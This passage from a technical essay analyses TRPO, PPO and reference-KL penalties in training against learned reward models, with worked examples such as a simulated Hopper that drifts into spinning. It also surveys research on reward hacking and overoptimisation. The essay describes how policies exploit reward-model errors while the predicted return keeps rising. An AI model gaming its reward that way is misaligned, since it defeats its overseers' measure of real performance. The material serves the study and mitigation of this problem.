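$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. With the same settings this is about 5,600$\varepsilon'$. If the divergence is at most 0.01 in every state, $\varepsilon'$ is at most 0.14$\varepsilon$, and the possible loss is about 800$\varepsilon$. The limit on the average now has a theoretical basis, but the worst case remains far larger than any possible gain. Achiam and colleagues likewise note that the penalties are steep when the discount factor is close to 1.

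### One update, step by step

The program first runs the current policy and records its trajectories. A single update in the 2015 Hopper experiments used a million simulated steps. In the 2017 version, the reward model then scored every step.

From these scores the program estimates how much better or worse each action was than the policy's average. The 2015 program added up the discounted rewards that followed the action. Many later programs also train a value network to predict the return from each state, and combine its predictions with the rewards:

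$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \big( \hat r_{t+l} + \gamma V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l}) \big)$$

Each term in large brackets measures how much better one step turned out than the value network predicted. Christiano and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.97, so a term 20 steps after an action counts about half as much as an immediate one. If the reward model overrates a way of landing, the estimates also rise for the torques that led up to it.

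The program then writes the surrogate as an average over the recorded steps, in which each estimated advantage is multiplied by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. The gradient $g$ of this average gives the change in the network's weights that raises the surrogate fastest for a given distance in weight space. But equal distances in weight space can mean very different changes in behaviour. Kakade's natural gradient (2002) corrects for this by measuring distance through the KL divergence. Near the old policy with weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$, the average divergence is approximately

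$$\tfrac{1}{2} (\theta - \theta_{\text{old}})^{\mathsf T} F\, (\theta - \theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, contains its second derivatives. The natural-gradient direction $x$ is the solution of $Fx = g$.

Two of Hopper's hinges might have bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and the surrogate might rise equally fast with both centres, so that $g = (1, 1)$. If only the centres can move, $F$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, which gives $x = (1, 0.01)$. Scaled to a divergence of 0.01, the step moves the centres by 0.141 and 0.0014. A step of the same length along the ordinary gradient would move each centre by 0.1, which is a full standard deviation for the narrower curve. This step would give a KL divergence of 0.5, fifty times the limit.

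For a real network, $F$ is too large to handle directly. The 2015 Hopper policy had 4,806 weights, so its matrix would have 23 million entries. The conjugate gradient method solves $Fx = g$ approximately without storing $F$, because it only needs the product of $F$ with one vector at a time. Schulman and colleagues found that ten rounds were enough. They also computed the products on a tenth of the data, so all ten together took about as much computation as one ordinary gradient.

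The program then scales the direction so that the approximate divergence equals $\delta$. The full step is $\beta x$, with

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{x^{\mathsf T} F x}}$$

The linear approximation to the surrogate and the quadratic approximation to the divergence can be poor over a step of this size, so the program checks the actual surrogate and divergence on its data. If the divergence exceeds $\delta$ or the surrogate hasn't improved, it shortens the step by a constant factor and tries again. Schulman and colleagues found that without this backtracking, large steps occasionally ruined the policy. The check uses only trajectories the program already has, so it doesn't measure how the new policy will score in states that those trajectories don't contain.

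### What the 2015 robot experiments showed

The evidence that TRPO improves policies at practical step sizes comes from experiments. Schulman and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots (a swimmer, a hopper and a two-legged walker) and on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The robots had hand-written rewards, mainly for forward speed, and the KL limit for them was 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the theoretical penalty was about 396$\varepsilon$ and the largest possible gain 14$\varepsilon$, so the theory did not guarantee improvement here either. TRPO still solved all four tasks and, averaged over five runs, found the best solutions of the methods compared.

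Kakade's natural gradient is the most informative comparison because it updates the policy in the same direction as TRPO. It replaces TRPO's limit with a fixed penalty coefficient, so the divergence can vary from update to update. With the best of a range of step sizes, it did well on the cart and the swimmer but never learned to hop or walk forward. Limiting the largest divergence in any state, as the theory requires, was feasible only on the cart task, where learning was somewhat slower but otherwise similar.

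In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) doubt that the limit explains TRPO's success. They point out that the lower bound favours very small steps, whereas TRPO always aims for the largest step within its limit. They also argue that the return can be too jagged a function of the policy's weights for a linear approximation to describe it well.

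Wang and colleagues offer the value network as an alternative explanation. In four common software libraries, TRPO trains this network separately from the policy, with 5 to 80 steps per update by default, while the plain policy gradient method takes one value step. Wang and colleagues gave the plain method more value steps and didn't limit the policy's movement. With 50 or more value steps, it matched PPO on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah and beat it on Ant and Humanoid, over five runs per task. This is good evidence that accurate advantages matter and that limiting the policy's movement isn't necessary on these benchmarks. It doesn't show that the limit is useless, since the plain method changes the policy only once per batch of data and so has less opportunity to move it too far.

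### When the reward model changes

The argument for steady improvement also holds only if the reward is fixed. If an update raises the expected return from 50 to 52 and the reward model is then refitted to new comparisons, the same policy might have an expected return of 40 under the new model. Even an algorithm that satisfied the lower bound exactly would guarantee improvement at each update only under the reward model used for that update.

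Citing Ho and Ermon's imitation learning work (2016), Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because the reward model changes during training. TRPO collects new trajectories for each update and can score them with the latest reward model. An algorithm that reuses old experience would have to rescore it or learn from outdated rewards. TRPO's value network does retain information from earlier rewards, so its predictions can be wrong for a while after the reward model changes.

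Normalising the predicted rewards has little effect on TRPO's policy update. If every reward doubles, the advantages, the gradient $g$ and the direction $x$ also double, but the factor $\beta$ halves, so the weights end up in the same place. TRPO therefore takes a step of about the same size whether the predicted rewards differ greatly between actions or barely at all. Rescaling does matter for the value network, which has to predict the returns, and for the entropy bonus, whose size is fixed.

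Entropy measures how spread out the policy's actions are, and the entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping them varied. Without the bonus, Hopper's bell curves may narrow as the policy settles on a way of moving. The robot then seldom tries anything different. Its behaviour also changes more slowly, because a limit of 0.01 lets a single curve's centre move by only 0.14 of a standard deviation per update, so a curve one tenth as wide can move only a tenth as far in torque. This may be harmless with a fixed reward, but new comparisons can greatly reduce the reward for the policy's current behaviour.

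Christiano and colleagues noted that TRPO relies on its step constraint to keep the policy exploring, and that this may not be enough when the reward changes. They therefore added an entropy bonus, the only TRPO setting they adjusted, of 0.01 for every robot task except Swimmer, where they used 0.001. At 0.01, halving the width of one hinge's bell curve reduces the bonus by about 0.007 per step, while the predicted rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The bonus therefore matters mostly when the choice of torque makes little difference to the predicted rewards.

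### PPO's clipping

PPO keeps the surrogate but removes the matrix, the conjugate gradient method and the explicit limit. Let $w_t$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and $b$ the half-width of the permitted band around 1. For each recorded step, the program maximises

$$\min\big( w_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\, 1-b,\, 1+b)\, \hat A_t \big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the band with the nearest edge. *KLip-PPO* (2026) gives 0.2 as the typical value of $b$.

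With an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped term is 3.0 and the clipped term is 2.4. PPO uses 2.4, which doesn't rise if the ratio grows further. With an advantage of −2 and the same ratio, the terms are −3.0 and −2.4, and PPO uses −3.0, so it can still lower the probability of a bad action that has become too likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the resulting objective as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped surrogate.

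Clipping only approximates a limit on KL divergence, because the same change in the policy can put the probability ratio inside or outside the band depending on which torque the program sampled. Suppose an update shifts one hinge's bell curve upwards by 0.141 standard deviations, which gives a divergence of 0.01. A torque one standard deviation above the old centre becomes 1.14 times as likely, which is inside the band, but a torque two standard deviations above it becomes 1.31 times as likely, which is outside.

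The ratio can also move well outside the clipping band. Before an update, all ratios equal 1, so the first gradient step is the same with or without clipping, and the formula doesn't limit its length. Later steps may push the ratio further because the same weights affect many states. Once a good action's ratio is above the band, its own term has zero gradient and can't move it back.

### How well the two algorithms keep to their limits

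Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, measured the average KL divergence and the largest probability ratios during training on simulated robots. TRPO kept the average divergence almost exactly within its limit, including on trajectories that the update hadn't used. PPO also kept the average divergence low when its settings were well tuned, but its largest ratios consistently went outside the band. The tuned TRPO limits were 0.04 for Walker, 0.07 for Humanoid and 0.13 for Hopper, well above the 0.01 used in 2015 and even further above the sizes the lower bound could justify.

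They also tested how much the choice of algorithm matters. Standard PPO code includes many additions that aren't part of the clipping formula, such as rescaled rewards, a particular way of setting the initial weights and a falling learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues removed these additions from PPO and gave similar ones to TRPO. Each of the average rewards below comes from at least 80 trained agents:

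| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with the additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The additions usually made more difference than the switch from TRPO to PPO, and PPO did better with the additions alone than with clipping alone. This weakens the case that clipping explains PPO's success. It also makes experiments with learned rewards harder to compare, because two programs labelled PPO can behave quite differently.

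Wang and colleagues also found in 2025 that PPO broke its ratio limit on Hopper. The standard version, which goes through each batch of data ten times, did so consistently. With a single pass, PPO stayed within the limit but earned less reward.

In a more recent comparison, PPO changed the policy much more than TRPO did. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used both methods to search for solar cell materials, reported KL divergences of 0.0038 to 0.0092 for TRPO, under a limit of 0.01. For PPO and a variant of it, the values were 0.03 to 0.37, and 40 to 64 percent of the ratios were clipped. The size of the gap is only a rough guide, because the programs logged different KL quantities and the comparison covers a single application.

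Programmers often add a direct check on the divergence to PPO. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes early stopping, where the program ends an update when the measured KL divergence passes a threshold. The measurement comes from a small sample, so by itself it doesn't guarantee a low divergence across all the states the policy visits. Another version of PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the surrogate and adjusts the penalty's weight after each update to keep the divergence near a target. This penalty applies to divergence from the previous policy, whereas the reference penalty applies to divergence from a fixed starting policy. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* lists other fixes, including Truly PPO (2020), which uses the KL divergence to decide when clipping applies and then pushes the ratio back.

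The bound is tighter in language model training. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each prompt as a state and each complete answer as a single action. The policy's answers don't affect which prompts come next, so the old and new policies face the same states. The constant $C$ therefore depends only on the range of the rewards, without the factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ that makes the guarantee for robots too weak to be useful.

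Fixed clipping still departs from the KL limit in that setting. Jia and colleagues work with GRPO and related methods. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it has an advantage of 7/8. If seven are correct, each has an advantage of only 1/8. Under a KL limit, the best ratio grows exponentially with the advantage, but a fixed band caps the ratio at the same value in both cases. Jia and colleagues widened the band for rare correct answers. A small reasoning model then answered 44.0 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems correctly on the first attempt, up from 41.3 percent with fixed clipping. An automatic check supplied the rewards in these experiments, so there was no learned reward model whose errors the larger updates could exploit.

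## Theory: why small updates still reach the model's errors

TRPO raises the predicted return, and the reward model's errors are part of that return. To separate them, write the predicted reward as the true reward plus an error:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + e(s,a)$$

The error is positive wherever the reward model scores an action too highly. A policy's expected return is the sum of these rewards, weighted by how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The return therefore splits in the same way, and for an update from $\pi$ to $\pi'$

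$$J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi) = \big[ J_{\hat r}(\pi') - J_{\hat r}(\pi) \big] - \big[ J_e(\pi') - J_e(\pi) \big]$$

Here $J_r$ is the true return, $J_{\hat r}$ the predicted return, and $J_e$ the reward model's error accumulated along the policy's trajectories. The change in true return equals the change in predicted return minus the change in accumulated error. TRPO's lower bound applies only to the predicted return, because the advantages are computed from predicted rewards.

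Suppose the reward model overrates spinning on the ground by 0.5 per step, and an update moves 5 percent of Hopper's visits from accurately scored states to spinning. With $\gamma = 0.995$ there are 200 discounted visits, so the accumulated error rises by $200 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 5$. If the predicted return rises by 4, the training curve shows an improvement even though the true return falls by 1.

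The accumulated error depends on the policy. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that training a language model changes which answers it gives, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate. An error in a state the policy doesn't reach contributes nothing to $J_e$ until an update leads the policy there. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the same split with the opposite sign, writing the true reward as a flawed reward plus a correction. They note that correcting a few transitions may recover the best behaviour, even when the flawed reward leads to a very poor policy.

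### When a single update helps

Let $g_r$ be the gradient of the true return with respect to the policy's weights, and $\hat g$ the gradient of the predicted return. TRPO moves the weights along the natural-gradient direction $F^{-1}\hat g$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the true return changes by approximately

$$\eta\; g_r^{\mathsf T} F^{-1} \hat g$$

To first order, the update raises the true return only if the product $g_r^{\mathsf T} F^{-1} \hat g$ is positive. With an accurate reward model, $\hat g = g_r$ and the product can't be negative. An error adds $g_r^{\mathsf T} F^{-1} g_e$, where $g_e$ is the gradient of the accumulated error, and this term can be negative enough to make the whole product negative. The KL limit affects the step size $\eta$ but not the sign of the product, so lowering it makes a harmful update smaller but not helpful.

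The sign of the change in true return also depends on how the algorithm measures distance. Take two hinges with Fisher entries of 1 and 100, and suppose that $\hat g = (1, 1)$ while $g_r = (1, -2)$. The ordinary gradient step lowers the true return, since $1 - 2 = -1$, while the natural-gradient step raises it, since $1 - 0.02 = 0.98$. If $g_r = (-1, 2)$ instead, the ordinary step raises the true return and the natural-gradient step lowers it, so neither direction is safer in general.

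In a task with one state and a separate weight for each action, the product equals the covariance between true and predicted reward under the current policy. An update then increases true reward as long as the two rewards are positively correlated over the actions the policy takes.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in terms of this kind of correlation. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits, and they say that hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their traffic simulations, a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed correlates well with short commutes when all the cars drive roughly as people do. But when the researchers trained the autonomous cars to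 maximise average speed, the correlation broke down, because the cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic moved fast while other drivers waited indefinitely.

### How limited steps add up

Each TRPO update starts from the latest policy and limits the KL divergence from that policy. We can see where a series of these updates leads in a task with a single state, one-step episodes and a softmax policy. The policy stores a number called a logit for each action, and the action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit.

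For this kind of policy, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that a natural-gradient step adds a multiple of each action's advantage to its logit. The advantage here is the predicted reward minus the policy's average, and the average disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. One step of size $\eta$ therefore gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\, \exp\big(\eta\, \hat r(a)\big)$$

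*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) notes that such a step approximates a TRPO update well when the step is small. Repeated updates multiply the exponentials, so their exponents add. If $T$ is the sum of all the step sizes so far, the policy is

$$\pi_T(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, \exp\big(T\, \hat r(a)\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. I.e. the whole history of training reduces to one number, the total tilt $T$. In tasks with many states, the advantages change as the policy changes, so the exponent in each state is a running total of advantages and not a fixed multiple of the predicted reward.

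The step constraint does not bound $T$. If the predicted rewards span a range of $R$, an increase in $T$ of $\sqrt{8\delta}/R$ always fits within the KL limit $\delta$, whatever the current policy, so an update that uses the whole limit raises $T$ by at least that much. For $\delta = 0.01$ and $R = 1.3$, this is 0.22 per update. Schulman and colleagues ran TRPO for 500 updates on each Atari game, and 500 updates at that rate would bring $T$ above 100.

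KL divergence also grows faster than the number of updates. One update with a limit of 0.01 can shift the bell curve for one of Hopper's hinges by 0.141 standard deviations. Ten updates in the same direction shift it by 1.41. The divergence from the starting policy is then 1.0, a hundred times the limit for one update. After 100 such updates, it is 100.

If the updates continue indefinitely, they lead to the best policy for whatever reward the program supplies. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) shows this for a version of TRPO that replaces the constraint with a penalty on each step, assuming that the reward stays fixed. With a frozen reward model, the updates lead to the policy with the highest predicted return, even if the model's errors inflate that prediction.

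The clipping in PPO and GRPO has no fixed reference policy either, because both methods compute the probability ratio against the policy that generated the latest data (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025).

### An example with three actions

Suppose Hopper has only three actions: stand, hop and spin on the ground. People value hopping most and spinning not at all. The reward model is exactly right about standing and hopping but gives spinning a high score:

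| Action | Starting probability | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.600 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hop | 0.399 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Spin | 0.001 | 0 | 1.5 |

The tilt formula gives the policy at every stage of training. The number of updates assumes exact advantages and a KL divergence of 0.01 per update:

| Total tilt $T$ | Updates | Stand | Hop | Spin | True return | Predicted return | Correlation of the two rewards |
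|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.310 | 0.683 | 0.007 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 4.5 | 9 | 0.087 | 0.862 | 0.050 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.034 | 0.828 | 0.138 | 0.67 | 0.88 | −0.70 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.007 | 0.592 | 0.401 | 0.47 | 1.08 | −0.96 |
| 10 | 21 | 0.001 | 0.267 | 0.732 | 0.21 | 1.31 | −0.99 |

At first the policy mainly replaces standing with hopping, and the reward model scores both correctly. The true return peaks near 0.71 at $T = 4.5$, after about nine updates. From then on, spinning grows mostly by replacing hopping, and the true return falls to 0.21 by $T = 10$. The predicted return rises throughout, so the decline can't be detected from it alone. Overoptimisation begins after the ninth update, but under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, hacking begins only around the seventeenth, when the true return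 drops below its starting value.

The correlation between the two rewards starts at 0.99, so this reward model would look excellent if tested on the starting policy's behaviour. The correlation falls to zero at the peak, as it must under the first-order test, and then turns strongly negative.

People would probably see very little spinning before training. In the 2017 robot tasks, they compared 700 pairs of clips, or 1,400 clips in total. If each clip were a single action from the starting policy, the chance that none of them showed a spin would be $0.999^{1400}$, or about 25 percent, and the score of 1.5 would then come entirely from the network's extrapolation. But a TRPO batch of a million steps, the size used for Hopper in 2015, would contain about 1,000 spins, and the reward model would score all of them.

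A lower starting probability of spinning gives little protection. Each unit of $T$ roughly doubles the odds of spinning against hopping. Spinning becomes as likely as hopping after about 17 updates if its starting probability is 0.001, and after about 23 if it is one in a million. The difference is small because the predicted rewards hardly vary once the policy has nearly settled on hopping, so the same KL limit permits a larger increase in $T$. But this calculation assumes exact advantages. At the lower starting probability, a batch of a million steps would contain only about one spin, so a real program's estimates would be very noisy, and it might miss the spin for some time.

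The example also depends on the reward model scoring a bad action above the best one. If the predicted reward for spinning were 0.7, the error would still be large, but hopping would have the highest score and the policy would eventually settle on it.

### Whether rare errors matter under other algorithms

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about rare actions, but for the ordinary policy gradient. Under that algorithm, with a separate logit $\theta_a$ for each action, training changes the logits at the rate

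$$\frac{d\theta_a}{dt} = \pi(a)\, A(a)$$

The factor $\pi(a)$ slows the growth of rare actions. In the Hopper example, the logit for hopping initially grows about 135 times as fast as the one for spinning. The natural gradient cancels this factor, so the logit for spinning grows about three times as fast as the one for hopping.

Shang and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only on sufficiently improbable outputs, training on either gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. This probability threshold shrinks exponentially with training time, by a factor of about 22,000 per unit of time when the longest feature vector has length 1, so the result is of little use for very long training. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that ordinary gradient ascent with exact gradients eventually reaches the best policy for the supplied reward, provided the steps are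 small enough and training can start from every state. If the reward model is frozen, the low probability of the outputs it misjudges can therefore delay exploitation but does not rule it out.

Some errors do no harm or even help. An action whose predicted reward is below the policy's initial average will generally lose probability, so its exact score matters little unless the action is actually the best one. Shang and colleagues show that the ordinary gradient can stall for a very long time on a mediocre output that starts out more probable than the best one. A reward model that underrates the mediocre output can speed up progress towards the best one.

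These results are for a single prompt, exact gradients and fixed features. In language model training with methods such as PPO and GRPO, the theory helped predict which reward models would work well, though the correlations were sometimes weak. A TRPO policy is a neural network whose weights affect many actions at once, so neither the cancelled factor nor the full damping describes it exactly. The comparison still shows that how soon a policy reaches an error depends on the algorithm as well as the reward model.

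### A penalty for distance from the starting policy

The reference penalty, unlike the step constraint, measures distance from a policy that stays the same throughout training. For the one-state task, the program maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, \hat r(a) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. To find the maximum, define a policy $\pi^*$ by

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(a)\, \exp\!\left( \frac{\hat r(a)}{\beta} \right)$$

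with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. This is the tilt formula with $T = 1/\beta$.

In this task, training with the penalty passes through the same policies as training without it. At total tilt $T$, the penalty cancels a fraction $\beta T$ of every difference in predicted reward, so at $T = 1/\beta$ the policy can't improve the penalised objective any further. TRPO rescales each step to use the full KL limit, so the penalty wouldn't slow training much and would only determine where it stops.

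With $\beta = 0.22$, the Hopper example stops at $T = 4.55$, almost exactly at the peak of the true return. With $\beta = 0.1$ it stops at $T = 10$, where the true return is 0.21. The penalty limits the drift in both cases, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it still allows enough for the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

Any $\beta$ between 0.17 and 0.33 gives a true return of at least 0.67 here, so the choice doesn't need to be very precise. But the right range depends on the reward model's error, which nobody has measured. If the model scored spinning at 2.5 instead of 1.5, the best value would be about 0.47, and $\beta = 0.22$ would lower the true return to 0.12. We can't tell which case applies from the predicted return alone.

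A fixed reference has costs too. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, study image generators trained with GRPO and use the same formula for the penalised optimum. It implies that the relative probability of two images is

$$\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(x_1)}{\pi_0(x_2)} \exp\!\left( \frac{\hat r(x_1) - \hat r(x_2)}{\beta} \right)$$

If two images have the same predicted reward, the penalty keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as under the starting policy, so a good image that started out rare stays just as rare relative to the other. He et al. also find that the penalty increasingly dominates training as the policy improves. Their method therefore periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained, and penalises only the images whose scores look unreliable.

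Replacing the reference would, by itself, bring back the problem with the step constraint. If $\beta = 0.5$, each stage of training ends after a tilt of 2. After five stages, each starting from the previous stage's policy, the total tilt is 10 and Hopper spends most of its time spinning. He and colleagues rely on their check for unreliable scores to prevent this drift.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet raise the more basic objection that keeping the policy near a reference suppresses some useful improvement and does not determine what the policy should be optimised for. In the Hopper example, no value of $\beta$ gives a true return above 0.71, although always hopping would earn 0.8. Reaching 0.8 requires a more accurate score for spinning.

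### What the step constraint contributes

The step constraint gives people time to correct that score. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that the natural-gradient update approaches a greedy choice of the highest-scoring action as the step size grows. In the Hopper example, one very large step would take the policy straight to constant spinning. The policy takes about nine updates to reach the peak with a limit of 0.01, and about 17 with a limit of 0.0025.

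The policy's errors become easier to find as it spins more often. Under the starting policy, people would have to watch about 2,300 clips for a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one spin. By the peak, when the policy spins 5 percent of the time, they would need only 45. If new comparisons then lowered the predicted reward for spinning to its true value of 0, another 4.5 units of tilt would raise the true return to 0.79 and make spinning rare again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this by asking people to compare the current policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, so that the comparisons show the behaviour that the flawed reward encourages.

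This benefit depends on new comparisons. If the reward model is frozen and the step constraint is tighter, the true return reaches the same peak and declines by the same amount, but over more updates. A fixed number of updates limits the drift, since $k$ updates in a consistent direction produce a divergence of roughly $k^2\delta$ from the starting policy. The constraint can therefore help if training stops early, but choosing when to stop requires some measure of the true return. In the example, stopping after nine updates would be ideal, and stopping after 21 would be worse than not training.

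### From action probabilities to visited states

In a long episode, a small change in action probabilities can also greatly change which states the policy visits, an effect the one-state task leaves out.

Suppose Hopper has a 0.1 percent chance per step of dropping into a spin on the ground from which it never gets up, and an update raises the chance to 1 percent. The KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities is 0.0067, within the limit of 0.01. But over an episode of 1,000 steps, the average share of time spent spinning rises from 37 percent to 90 percent. If the reward model overrates spinning by 1 per step, the total undiscounted error rises from 368 to 900.

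A reference penalty on action probabilities has the same weakness. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that chooses insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, using a predicted reward that puts too much weight on insulin's cost. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy had similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true return in general. They instead propose penalising the difference between the two policies' visitation distributions.

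The researchers tested both kinds of penalty with PPO. In the glucose task, the base policy had a true reward of −72,600, and training without a penalty reduced it to −599,000. The best KL penalty on action probabilities gave −73,400, which prevented the collapse but did not improve on the base policy. The best penalty on visited states and actions gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. These are medians of five runs, and the researchers chose each penalty's weight by its true reward, which a real user couldn't do. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent when a language model answers a single prompt, but they differ when it holds a conversation or uses tools.

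Penalising distance in visited states doesn't always work either. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in each of four small grid worlds: a safe starting policy, one that exploited the flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward. The policies came from DDQN, a value-learning algorithm without a step constraint. The paper tested whether any penalty weight would rank the true-reward policy above the other two, using KL divergence to measure distance in visited states. In two of the grid worlds, no weight did so in any of ten runs. Depending on how the policy chose its actions, such a weight existed in 0 or 40 percent of runs in the third world and in 50 or 100 percent in the fourth. A weight large enough to rule out exploitation often ruled out the true-reward policy as well, because good behaviour can also require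 visiting states that the starting policy seldom reached.

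## Theory: what a small average error does and does not guarantee

Developers usually test a reward model by holding back some of the comparisons and counting how many it predicts correctly. A high count means that the model's error is small on average for behaviour like that in the comparisons, but it doesn't guarantee that a policy can safely train on the model. In the three-action example, the reward model that led Hopper to spin constantly would misrank at most 0.2 percent of pairs drawn from the starting policy.

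### When two rewards can never conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what it would take to rule out exploitation altogether. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards rank in opposite order:

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi') > J_{\hat r}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_r(\pi') < J_r(\pi)$$

If the pair is unhackable, no change that raises the predicted return can lower the true return, whichever algorithm makes the change.

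Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the supplied reward gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the pair of true and supplied rewards is unhackable. If it gives a reward only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then gets a higher supplied reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which has a true reward of 2.

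That robot picks a fixed set of rooms. If it can choose at random, as TRPO's policies do, the harmless case is no longer harmless. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 under both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the supplied reward and 1 under the true one, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

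The proof uses the fact that a return is a weighted sum of visit counts, with the rewards as weights. Each reward therefore has a single direction that increases its return fastest, among the changes in visit counts that the environment allows. Let the unit vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ be these directions for the two rewards, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. A small move along $u_1 - u_2$ changes the first return in proportion to $1 - c$ and the second in proportion to $-(1 - c)$. Unless the directions coincide, the first return rises and the second falls, and some small change to the policy produces this move.

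If a policy gives every action some probability, the set of policies within any positive KL divergence of it also contains an open subset. So neither TRPO's step constraint nor a limit on the distance from a reference policy can make an imperfect reward model unhackable. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies with nearly the highest predicted return doesn't help either.

Hopper's states and torques are continuous, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but a similar argument does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which mainly studies errors in an agent's model of its environment, restates the problem in terms of gradients. Two returns conflict if, starting from some policy, moving in one direction raises one return and lowers the other. For a neural network policy, such a direction exists in weight space wherever the gradients of the two returns don't point the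 same way.

By contrast, for any reward and almost any finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues construct a second reward that is unhackable with the first but not equivalent to it. They change the first reward gradually and stop when two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Someone choosing between ten saved policies has a finite set, but the theorem only shows that a suitable reward exists, and a reward fitted to comparisons may not be suitable.

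Hackability is a very strict test because it counts reversals of any size, including cases where behaviour with a high true reward gets a low predicted one. Training is unlikely to produce such behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, and add that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which compares the result of training with a base policy, is less strict. Since nearly every imperfect reward model fails the stricter test, it is more useful to ask how much an error of a given size can reduce the return.

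### From average error to lost return

Wang, Liu and Blanchet answer this for a policy that responds to prompts. Suppose the reward model's average absolute error is at most $\varepsilon$ over the answers in a training distribution $\mu$. In its simplest form, their result is

$$J_r(\pi) \ge J_{\hat r}(\pi) - \varepsilon\, C_\pi, \qquad C_\pi = \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

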